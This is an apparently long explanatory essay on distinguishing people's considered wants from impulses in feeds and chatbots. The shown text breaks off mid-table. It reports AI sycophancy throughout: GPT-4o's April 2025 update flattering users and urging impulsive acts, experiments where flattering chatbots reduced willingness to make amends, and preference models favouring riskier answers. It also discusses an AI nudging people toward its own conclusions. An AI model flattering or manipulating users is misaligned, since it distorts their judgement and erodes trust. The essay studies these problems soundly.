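Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips in a nearby bowl. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping that someone would move it. If the guest had been eating salad, the host would probably be right to bring more. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform, like the host, means well and isn't trying to make money at its users' expense, but can observe only how long people stay, not how much they benefit.

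In one model of how people use a feed, each user has an impulsive self and a deliberate self. After each item, the impulsive self reacts first. With probability p, the item appeals to it, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to keep going. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, taking into account what the impulsive self is likely to do.

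The simplest case is a user whose deliberate self wants only one item, such as a message from a friend. Let L be the average number of items they see once the app is open. They see one for certain. With probability p, impulse carries them on to another, and from there the session continues exactly as if it had just begun, with L items to come on average. So

L = 1 + p × L, which gives L = 1 ÷ (1 − p).

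If p is 0.5, the user sees 2 items on average, and if p is 0.9, they see 10. The average doesn't depend on the items' value, so a platform can make sessions five times as long by raising p from 0.5 to 0.9, even if every item after the first is worthless to the user.

The value of the items affects only whether the user opens the app. Suppose the message is worth 6 to the user, and the time each item takes would have been worth 1 elsewhere. The user's net benefit is then 6 − L.

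| p | Average items per session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10, if they opened the app | −4, so they stay away |

A platform that measures only session length would see steady improvement down to the third row, where the user gains nothing. After one more change meant to lengthen sessions, the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

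Long sessions can also be a good sign. In the full model, the deliberate self still wants more after each item with probability q, and the average session lasts 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items. If q is 0.9 and p is 0, that is also 10 items, but the user wanted all of them. If each wanted item is worth 12, this user's net benefit is 110, while someone who wanted one item and saw nine more on impulse has a net benefit of 2, though the platform records ten items for both. Some content, such as a gripping documentary, is both harder to put down and more worthwhile. For such content, longer sessions go with greater benefit up to a point and with less benefit beyond it.

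Kleinberg and colleagues say they count the deliberate self's preferences as the person's actual ones, a normative assumption that the model depends on. In the model, a man who meant to watch one clip but laughed at nine more gets no value from the nine, because his deliberate self wanted only the first. The model also leaves out habit, so a long session today doesn't make one tomorrow any more likely.

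### Asking Twitter users about their feeds

In April 2023 Twitter was ranking tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. The company's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with a ranked feed than with a chronological one. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users whether they wanted the tweets that the ranked feed selected.

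For a study in February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranked feed would have shown each of them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then saw all these tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Readers rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, a very small difference. But they rated the political tweets in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The ranked political tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets also expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

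This is what one would expect if anger appealed to the impulsive self. But someone can dislike reading what their opponents say and still want to know about it, and a survey question about "tweets like this" doesn't separate the two. Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so that person had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other. So the users' stated wants were not clearly wiser than their clicks. However, the ranking algorithm had already chosen half of these tweets for engagement, and a larger pool might have included polite opponents whom people would have liked to read.

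### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured both self-control and habit. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts and had them install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

One randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people couldn't override it immediately. Although nobody paid them to, 78% set limits that constrained them and were still using them in the last weeks of the study. Over twelve weeks, the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limits. People who would pay to restrict their own future choices must expect to choose something they don't now want,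 and nobody could learn that from a log of their scrolling.

In the other part of the experiment, people earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Some of their earlier use had therefore been habit. A company that takes heavy use as evidence of a strong want is partly measuring habits formed by past use of its own app.

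Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and attributed 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems made worse by habit. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, such as that the limits removed self-control problems completely. Most of the other assumptions they tried made the figure larger. Their surveys guided people through setting limits to match the screen time they called ideal, so a limit buried in a settings menu would probably have much less effect.

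People who cut down reported being only slightly better off. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and had no clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy paper that returns to the experiment, compares this with gains of about 0.09 and 0.05 in two other studies, in which people deactivated Facebook or Instagram for several weeks. It also reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. A company that adjusted everyone's feed for the average of 48 minutes would be wrong about most of its users. Short videos have become far more popular since 2020, so today's figures may be quite different.

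### How approval trains a chatbot

Chatbot developers can train models directly on people's approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores its model's answers with several reward signals and trains the model to produce higher-scoring answers. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company decides how much weight each signal gets.

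Changing the signals' weights can change which answer wins even when no score changes. Suppose someone asks whether to leave their job tomorrow to sell candles. A candid answer scores 7 on the main signal and 4 on a signal based on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 8. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 6.4 to 5.6. If its share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 6.2 to 5.8. Training then makes flattery more common in every conversation with similar scores.

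According to OpenAI, an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT, more flattering. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press under an answer. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, among other things. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and it didn't report an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

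Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, though none of them measured *sycophancy*, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users too much. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight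 to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI later said the release was "the wrong call". But it gave no figures for how many users disliked the new model, and the approval it had measured beforehand was presumably sincere. The company withdrew the update partly because of its own judgement about how a chatbot should treat people, the kind of judgement it had set aside a few days earlier.

### Losing GPT-4o

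In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days the company brought the old model back for paying subscribers. The protesters wanted the model they had talked to for months, not the April update, which had lasted only a few days.

If wants are aims that persist when circumstances change, these people wanted GPT-4o, because they campaigned to get it back when they lost their usual access to it. Many of them also endorsed their attachment and resented the suggestion that it was unhealthy. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users approved of, so their endorsement may be suspect, as Beth's was after the brainwashers made her devoted to work.

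An attachment can reflect a real want even if a product helped to create it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence that people form many of their preferences by interacting with things, tools and other people. In one of their examples, YouTube's recommendations turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. The fan may be right to be grateful. People also come to love their friends by spending time with them, and those friends also learn what pleases them.

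A more useful test is John Christman's condition that people would not have resisted the process if they had paid attention to it. Suppose two users learn how ratings shaped the model. One liked its warm tone and doesn't mind where the tone came from. The other had felt that the model understood him, and is dismayed to learn that it would have agreed with almost anyone. He wanted to be understood, and the model only seemed to provide that. Both might have signed the same petition, but only her attachment passes the test.

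We would learn less by waiting to see whether people stop missing the model. In the phone experiment, people's habits weakened after a few weeks of using the apps less, and an attachment to a chatbot might weaken in the same way. But people also gradually recover from losing a friend, and that doesn't mean they never wanted the friendship. Offering people another model with the same manner would at least show whether they wanted the manner, and so switched happily, or refused because they wanted GPT-4o in particular, as the man in love wants one particular woman's love.

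### Flattery and later regret

Controlled experiments have since tested whether people rate flattery more highly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

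Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot endorsed what half of them had done and disapproved of what the others had done. Afterwards, the people whose actions it had endorsed were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people rated the flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

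Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". They may have wanted an outside opinion and believed they were getting one. If so, they made the same kind of mistake as the man who chose a spoonful of wasabi because he thought it was avocado. Their high ratings would then reflect a desire for fair judgement, but a company that trained on those ratings would provide less of it.

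The experiments leave some room for doubt. They compared flattery only with disapproval, leaving out a neutral chatbot because people tended to take neutral answers as approval. People might prefer a kind but candid answer to both. In the real quarrels, no outsider had judged who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in quarrels that the forum had already judged against them.

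Cheng and colleagues collected their ratings straight after the conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found some evidence of what people think later. They automatically analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They looked for exchanges that could lead people to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements, or let the AI act for them on matters close to their values. In some conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send the chatbot's answers word for word.

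Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, which risked distorting someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, the kind of reward function that developers fit to people's choices between answers. Although trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

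In about 50 cases, users said they had sent messages the chatbot had drafted or coached them on, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it at once, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The technology site The Decoder reports that ratings were below average in conversations where people had acted on the chatbot's output, but not in those where people had come to believe something false. Sharma and colleagues found that most of this second group kept their false beliefs. Asking for a rating a week later would therefore reveal mistakes that people had discovered, but not false beliefs they still held.

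Regret is also imperfect evidence about the messages. The analysis covered one conversation at a time, so it counted only people who told the chatbot what had happened. Someone whose message led to a reconciliation had less reason to go back and say so. Someone who got no reply may call their message inauthentic when what really bothered them was the lack of a reply.

### When people want what they choose

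Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". People defer to doctors, priests and older sisters, often for good reasons. A tired man who can't face writing to his landlord may want a finished letter and no questions about his values. If a company trains its chatbot to withhold the letter for his own good, the company is being paternalistic, meaning it overrides his choice because it thinks it knows better.

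The evidence on phones gives this objection some support. In the opening survey of the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, about 42% of people didn't want to change how much they used their phones, and most thought their phones made their lives better. Even if self-control problems cause 31% of use, as one estimate has it, the other 69% has other causes. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform provides its American users with between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. These sums depend heavily on assumptions, but they suggest that people can use something more than they would like and still be much better off with it. Heavy use may also be fully wanted, for example by someone housebound who spends six hours a day online.

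People in the phone experiment set their own limits, so the limits didn't override anyone. Some versions let people extend a limit after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. This meant they were deciding about the near future instead of the next second, when temptation is strongest. Tools like these help people who know they have a problem and want to solve it. Teenagers may not yet have a settled view of how much social media is good for them, and Allcott and colleagues expect them to show little interest in limits.

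Individual limits also don't help someone who uses a platform only because everyone else does. Allcott and colleagues describe research by Bursztyn and others on people who would prefer a platform not to exist but stay on it for fear of missing out. Their use shows only that they prefer being on it to being left out, much as the man in the well preferred paying for the rope to staying down there.

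Anyone who wants to discount some choices needs a rule for identifying them. Allcott and colleagues suggest calling a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, but use it when it is there. If they would happily allow themselves more of it, the feature is merely engaging. Courts may soon need such a distinction. In March 2026, in the first of thousands of similar cases to reach trial, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

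The rule still gives priority to what people choose in advance, and the choices themselves can't justify that priority. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that every method of filtering out distorted preferences relies on a value judgement from outside the preferences. A company that stopped filtering and gave people what they respond to would still have to judge which responses count. Twitter's engineers chose to count two minutes spent looking at a tweet, and OpenAI's staff chose how much a thumbs-up should weigh against other signals. Users chose neither, so a company that leaves these settings alone isn't simply deferring to its users.

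## Methods for learning considered wants, or for doing without them

Developers who don't want to train AI systems on impulses have two options. They can try to infer people's considered wants, the ones they would still endorse after informed reflection, from their clicks and ratings. Or they can build systems that follow agreed rules or copy what people do, and so don't need to know what people want. Behaviour alone can't show whether someone acted on a want or an impulse, so every method needs an assumption that doesn't come from behaviour.

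### What a wiser self would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky defines Fred's *volition* as what he would have asked for if he had known where the diamond was. In the full proposal, a very powerful AI would study detailed models of people's minds to predict humanity's volition, then act on it. This volition is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together".

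Here, the wish to be a better person separates wants from impulses. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is simply hatred of Steve. It also finds that he thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If it predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, it leaves the killing out of his volition. As with the craving of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, the AI discounts Fred's urge because the person rejects it, but the Fred who rejects it doesn't exist yet. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, adds perfect self-knowledge and better self-control to the list of improvements.

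Yudkowsky names three ways the prediction could go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. He would accept box B at once, but he might need years of education to follow what a much wiser Fred wanted. If there is too much spread and muddle, the AI should stop instead of guessing. Yudkowsky also suggests trusting distant selves more when they object than when they ask for something. If our very distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't follow, that may be a good reason not to destroy cheesecakes, but it's a poor reason to fill our lives with them.

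The order in which reflection happens may change its conclusion. For example, if Huckleberry Finn knew more, he would presumably see that slavery is wrong and be glad that he protected Jim. But at the time, he wished he were someone with the willpower to turn Jim in. An AI that first gave an imagined Huck more knowledge, and then made him the person he wished to be, would conclude that he wanted to protect Jim. If it began by removing what Huck saw as his weaknesses, it might remove the sympathy that would have led him to see that slavery is wrong.

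Less dramatic choices have the same problem. Someone unsure about having children might spend a year around her friends' babies and then a year travelling, or the reverse, and the first year could change how she judges the second. Yudkowsky accepts that Freds who had different luck while learning would probably design different AIs, and that different starting definitions of volition may settle into different stable answers, though they may all converge. In his proposal, the AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree and otherwise leaves options open. This is cautious, but nobody knows how much agreement there would be. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone, on reflection, might want not to be turned into paperclips. If people agree on little more than that, the AI could prevent catastrophes and do almost nothing else.

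Some philosophers doubt that anyone who treats a person's own wants as authoritative can justify replacing them with an improved self's wants. The replacement looks harmless in the example of Fred's boxes because the new fact only tells him how to get what he already wants, whereas making him less hateful changes what he wants. Yudkowsky argues for going further because people once accepted slavery as normal, and present generations may be making mistakes as bad. That is a good reason to hope for moral growth, but it assumes that we can tell growth from other changes in what people want.

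Nobody has tested extrapolated volition, and it's hard to see how anyone could check its answers, since the idealized self whose judgment counts never exists. Yudkowsky doesn't recommend the method to human helpers. He thinks that if someone has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that.

### Adding up partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal wants, proposed in 2019 to build an account of what people want out of the preferences they have now. He starts with *partial preferences*, which are comparisons someone makes in their head between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and not being rich. The plan has four steps.

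1. Identify the partial preferences in a person's mental models, including ones they would form if someone asked a short question. Long questions are ruled out because they could create the preference they ask about.
2. Give each preference a weight according to how strongly the person holds it.
3. Use the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, to raise or lower those weights.
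4. Combine everything into one reward function.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the procedure as working from the top down. The procedure combines the most abstract preferences first, uses the result to adjust how it combines those at the next level, and eventually produces a score for every possible history of the world.

Suppose that for the woman who watches another episode instead of going to sleep, the pull of the episode has a weight of 6 and her preference for a rested morning has a weight of 4. She also wishes that cliffhangers didn't decide her bedtime. If this wish halves the pull to 3, her preference for rest outweighs it. If the wish reduces the pull by only a quarter, to 4.5, the pull still outweighs her preference for rest. Armstrong doesn't want the more abstract preference to win every time, because a vague wish to live up to some standard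 shouldn't cancel a strong love for another person. So whoever designs the procedure has to decide how much a wish of a given strength can reduce a pull, and nothing in the woman's mind determines the answer.

Armstrong's plan still counts impulses, at whatever weight they have left, and looks for compromises between wants. For instance, an altruist with violent tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games. The plan also corrects mistakes of fact. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy, the AI keeps the want for happiness and drops the want to date that person. But the plan doesn't make people wiser, so a bigot's reward function will still be bigoted.

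Armstrong explicitly makes the normative assumption that certain comparisons inside people's heads count as their preferences. This avoids the impossibility theorem, which covers only behaviour, but the AI would need to recognise these comparisons in a brain, or infer them from what people say when they have little reason to lie. Extending them to unfamiliar cases would be harder still. For example, one commenter preferred a world with more good experiences, but had no idea how to tell which physical systems have experiences.

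Armstrong also expects most people to reject a machine's account of what they really prefer. He considers letting the AI nudge people towards its answer if everyone is confident that the answer is safe. Nudging them would remove one of the few available checks, because their agreement would no longer be evidence that the AI had understood them.

### A chatbot that asks questions first

Reflection is easier to study in real people. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system in which a language model asks people about what they value and then judges new cases on their behalf. In one study, people decided whether a character in a simple computer game was behaving respectfully. The character picked apples on a grid divided into four orchards, each belonging to a different character.

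1. The system sorts many recorded games into groups of similar ones and shows the person a typical game from each group.
2. The person explains why the behaviour in each game is or isn't respectful.
3. The language model guesses which features the person is relying on, such as staying in one's own orchard, and suggests others they might consider.
4. The person responds. If their idea of respect has changed, they go back over the examples.
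5. The system finds the new game it is least sure about and asks about that one.
6. The language model uses the whole conversation to classify further games.

To find the uncertain game in step 5, the system takes the difference between the probabilities that a game is respectful and disrespectful, and subtracts it from 1. A game with a 90% chance of being respectful and a 10% chance of being disrespectful has an uncertainty of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A game with chances of 55% and 45% has an uncertainty of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the system asks about that game.

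The first study had 21 participants from the University of Waterloo. The second had nine, who decided what a self-driving car should do when it couldn't avoid harming someone. After the conversation, everyone judged 50 cases, and Blair and colleagues tested the system on 20 of them. They compared it with a similar system that collected people's explanations but had no reflective dialogue with them, and with small neural networks trained on up to 30 of each person's judgements.

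| Method | Respect in the game | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Guided reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on one person's judgements | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's judgements | 48% | 77% |

The network that learned from everyone did no better on respect than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, because people meant such different things by the word. They used 12 different features between them, and only one pair of participants relied on the same set. Guided reflection did best in this study. The ordinary networks did much better in the car dilemmas, where people agreed more.

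Blair and colleagues say their method needs few examples, and it did use only four per person in the first study and six in the second. But the conversations took 16 and 18 minutes on average, longer than people took to judge all 50 cases, so people would have taught the car more by spending that time labelling dilemmas.

The version with the dialogue clearly did better than the version without it, although the car study had only nine people, so the size of the benefit there is very uncertain (between 4 and 27 points). It's less clear that *reflection* helped, because the dialogue also gave the language model more text to work from, and the benefit appeared even for people whose opinions didn't change. Only 7 of the 21 people in the first study, and 1 of the 9 in the second, went back over the examples after changing their minds.

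When people's ideas did change, the system was partly responsible. Several participants revised their definition of respect after reading the features it suggested. They then judged the test cases with the revised definition, so some of the system's accuracy may come from having influenced the people it was predicting. The studies also involved no temptation. Participants judged a character in a game, which is unlike deciding at midnight whether to watch one more episode. Nobody has yet shown that this method would favor a person's considered want over a strong impulse.

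### Describing values in more detail

A list of preferences records what someone chose but not why. Researchers have proposed several richer descriptions that might make impulses easier to spot.

Edelman and colleagues call their approach *thick models of value*. These models limit what can count as a value, much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence, without dictating which values anyone should hold. One such model defines a value as something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice, if it matters to them as part of living well and not just as a means to something else. Openness with a friend could be a value under this definition, but a compulsion to scroll is not. If a user says they want to live healthily, an assistant would find out whether they care about vitality and joy in movement, or something else, instead of optimising their blood test results.

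Klingefjord and colleagues tried this in a study that Edelman and colleagues describe. A language model interviewed Americans about questions such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first answered with something like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible." When asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, they mentioned, for example, whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map of which values people considered wiser. Of a representative sample, 89% agreed that the process and result were fair, even if their own value lost.

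That is impressive agreement on a divisive subject, but people can think a process fair without it having found what they want. The interview may also favour people who describe themselves well. Joe, who prides himself on his ambition and gazes out of the window, could speak eloquently about what he attends to when choosing how to spend an evening. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that in long conversations with an AI, it is hard to tell people's own values from suggestions they accepted. They raise this against methods that store values as plain text, but it applies to any interview that a language model conducts. They also describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

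de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposes inferring some values from others. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, though he has never met the cousin or seen how they behave around scorpions. He infers it from other things that almost everyone cares about, such as staying healthy. His formula is

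value of an outcome = its value for its own sake + the difference it makes to other things the person values.

In his main example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose having flu is worth −10 to her, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 to her, even if she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she believed she was immune, it would be worth nothing. An AI could also reason backwards from her appointment to infer that she doesn't want flu, whereas an AI without this structure might conclude that she values the injection itself.

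This method could help with situations that a person has never faced, including disasters that nobody has faced. It helps less with impulses. If an AI watches someone scroll and can't find anything the scrolling leads to, it would conclude from the formula that they value scrolling for its own sake, as they might value music. The method also relies on people connecting means to ends sensibly, and Anna Salamon's explanation of Joe was that human brains are bad at this. De Font-Reaulx reports no experiment, and he leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to smoke only because they think it is harmless.

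An agent could also look at what people enjoy. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, uses the example of a game in which children point at one of two trays of treats and receive the *other* tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get two, although they understand the rule. An observer who went by their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Sotala suggests, as a preliminary conjecture, that values are concepts to which the brain has attached good or bad feelings, because they sum up situations that were rewarding in the past. On this definition, Berridge's "liking" matters more than "wanting", and "wanting" something without liking it is closer to a compulsion. The definition would exclude the radio man's urge and many addicts' cravings, but it would include any impulse that people enjoy giving in to, such as users' preference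 for the flattering chatbot they rated so highly.

Kanwal and Tran keep all these states and arrange them in four layers. From bottom to top, these are short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values such as security or kindness. No layer automatically takes priority. An AI may try to make people better off only within five constraints. It should avoid setting the layers against one another, act so that people later approve of what happened, limit how much it changes them, avoid making their factual beliefs less accurate, and preserve their options when it is unsure what they want.

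Kanwal and Tran measure influence by comparing a person's predicted preferences with the ones they would have had under some baseline. Suppose someone's taste for short videos would stay at 3 out of 10 without a recommender system, but would rise to 4, 5 and 6 over three months with one. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If the designers had set a limit of 5, the system would have to recommend something else.

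Each constraint makes up for a weakness in another. If later approval were the only test, the brainwashers who made Beth devoted to her work would pass it. The limit on influence should rule them out, but that limit depends on the baseline. Leaving a gambling addict's preferences alone means leaving the person addicted, and Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline fails in such cases. The layers can also come into harmony in the wrong way, as they would if someone who scrolls instead of phoning a friend felt no conflict because they had stopped caring about the friend.

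A stricter rule, which Kanwal and Tran take from Carroll and colleagues, would allow an AI to act only if the action is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so a system that followed the rule might seldom act. Kanwal and Tran prefer adjustable limits, but they don't say where to set them, and they haven't tested the approach.

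### Norms for a role

A good tutor doesn't hand over the answers to a take-home exam, however much a student wants them. The tutor doesn't have to work out whether the request is a considered want or a moment of panic, because the norms of tutoring forbid it either way. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should align AI systems with norms of this kind. They reject what they call the *preferentist* approach, which holds that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rationality means maximising expected satisfaction of those preferences, and that a well-aligned AI serves them. They propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant.

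This method uses evidence from communities rather than from any one person's behaviour. Edelman and colleagues describe early technical work in which AI agents learn norms by looking for shared patterns of behaviour that individual desires don't explain. Norms also need interpreting, because an AI moderator that mechanically enforces a ban on slurs may punish members of a minority for reclaiming a word that others use against them.

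Role norms can rule out exploiting people's impulses without anyone having to decide in each case what is an impulse. But many roles require knowing what someone wants. An architect who follows every professional standard still has to find out what kind of house the client would like to live in, and the client may be confused about that. Some roles are also too new to have settled norms. People disagree about whether an AI companion should behave like a friend, a therapist or a character in a story, and these have very different duties towards a lonely person.

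AI companies already write down something like role norms. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganised the document that describes how the company's models should behave. The document now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that the models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and should normally treat people's instructions as the clearest evidence of what they value.

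Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, divides the evidence more finely. Anthropic asks Claude to consider what someone immediately wants from a request, the deeper goals behind it, and any unstated standards a good answer should meet. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, while giving weight to their long-term wellbeing. Anthropic considers reliance on the AI acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code probably just wants the code, but if they have said that they want to become a better programmer, Claude should take that into account.

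Suppose a man has told a chatbot he wants to stop staying up late, and at midnight he asks it for another chapter of the story they are writing together. OpenAI's approach starts from the request, though his earlier remark is also evidence of his intent, and care for him could count against continuing. Anthropic's approach considers his deeper goal separately from the start. Under either approach, the chatbot could mention the time and then write the chapter if he still wants it. Both companies leave a lot to the model's judgement, and their documents describe intended behaviour, so they don't show how the models actually behave.

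Edelman and colleagues criticised an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, and Anthropic's earlier method of training models on written principles, for using words like "helpful" without explaining what helpfulness involves or how it relates to other values. More explanation makes such words easier to apply, but "wellbeing" and "what people value" still don't settle the hard cases. The companies also wrote these documents themselves, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to have a say.

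### Copying the person

An AI system can also predict what someone would do without working out what they want. In *imitation learning*, a program trains on records of someone's actions until it acts as they would in the same situations. Language models can similarly imitate a named person's words.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model predicted each person's answers to a large social survey and was right about 69% of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own first answers 81% of the time, so the simulations did about 85% as well as the people did. Simulations given only basic demographic facts did 71% as well, so those facts account for much of the success.

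A larger set of tests in 2025 was less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues compared people with their "digital twins" on 164 outcomes from 19 studies. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The two results are compatible, because a simulation can match many answers by giving the common one and still be bad at predicting how one person differs from the next.

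Even a perfect copy would keep the person's impulses along with their wants, and the training data would determine which of them showed. If developers trained a copy of the scroller on interviews, it would probably say how much it wanted to phone the friend, while a copy trained on the phone's log would open the feed. Neither behavior would be a copying error. Developers could train only on the person's better days, but then they would be deciding which days counted as better.

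Sometimes a copy is what people need. de Font-Reaulx mentions research on predicting the preferences of patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Relatives and doctors often ask what such a patient would have chosen, and a good copy could help them answer. A copy is less helpful when someone wants to choose *better* than they usually do, because it repeats their mistakes. A copy of a chess player will lose the games that the player would have lost, and a copy of a person who always underestimates how long work takes will miss the same deadlines.

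Copies are also unreliable in situations the person has never faced. Suppose a program copying a driver makes a mistake 1% of the time in familiar situations. Over 20 familiar decisions, it would average 0.2 mistakes. But a mistake may take the car somewhere the driver never went, where the program has nothing to copy. If it gets every decision wrong after its first mistake, the expected number of mistakes rises to about 2. More varied records of the person's behavior reduce this problem, but they can't cover situations that have never existed.

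### What each method takes for granted

The woman watching the series plans each afternoon to go to bed on time, but watches another episode on eight nights out of ten. The methods would handle her case differently because each treats a different thing as authoritative.

| Method | Normative assumption | What it would probably conclude about her |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated volition | A better-informed and improved self has authority over the present one | Whatever that self would choose, which might be neither sleep nor the series |
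| Preference synthesis | Comparisons in her head are her preferences, and it makes sense to weigh them against each other | A compromise, with fewer episodes |
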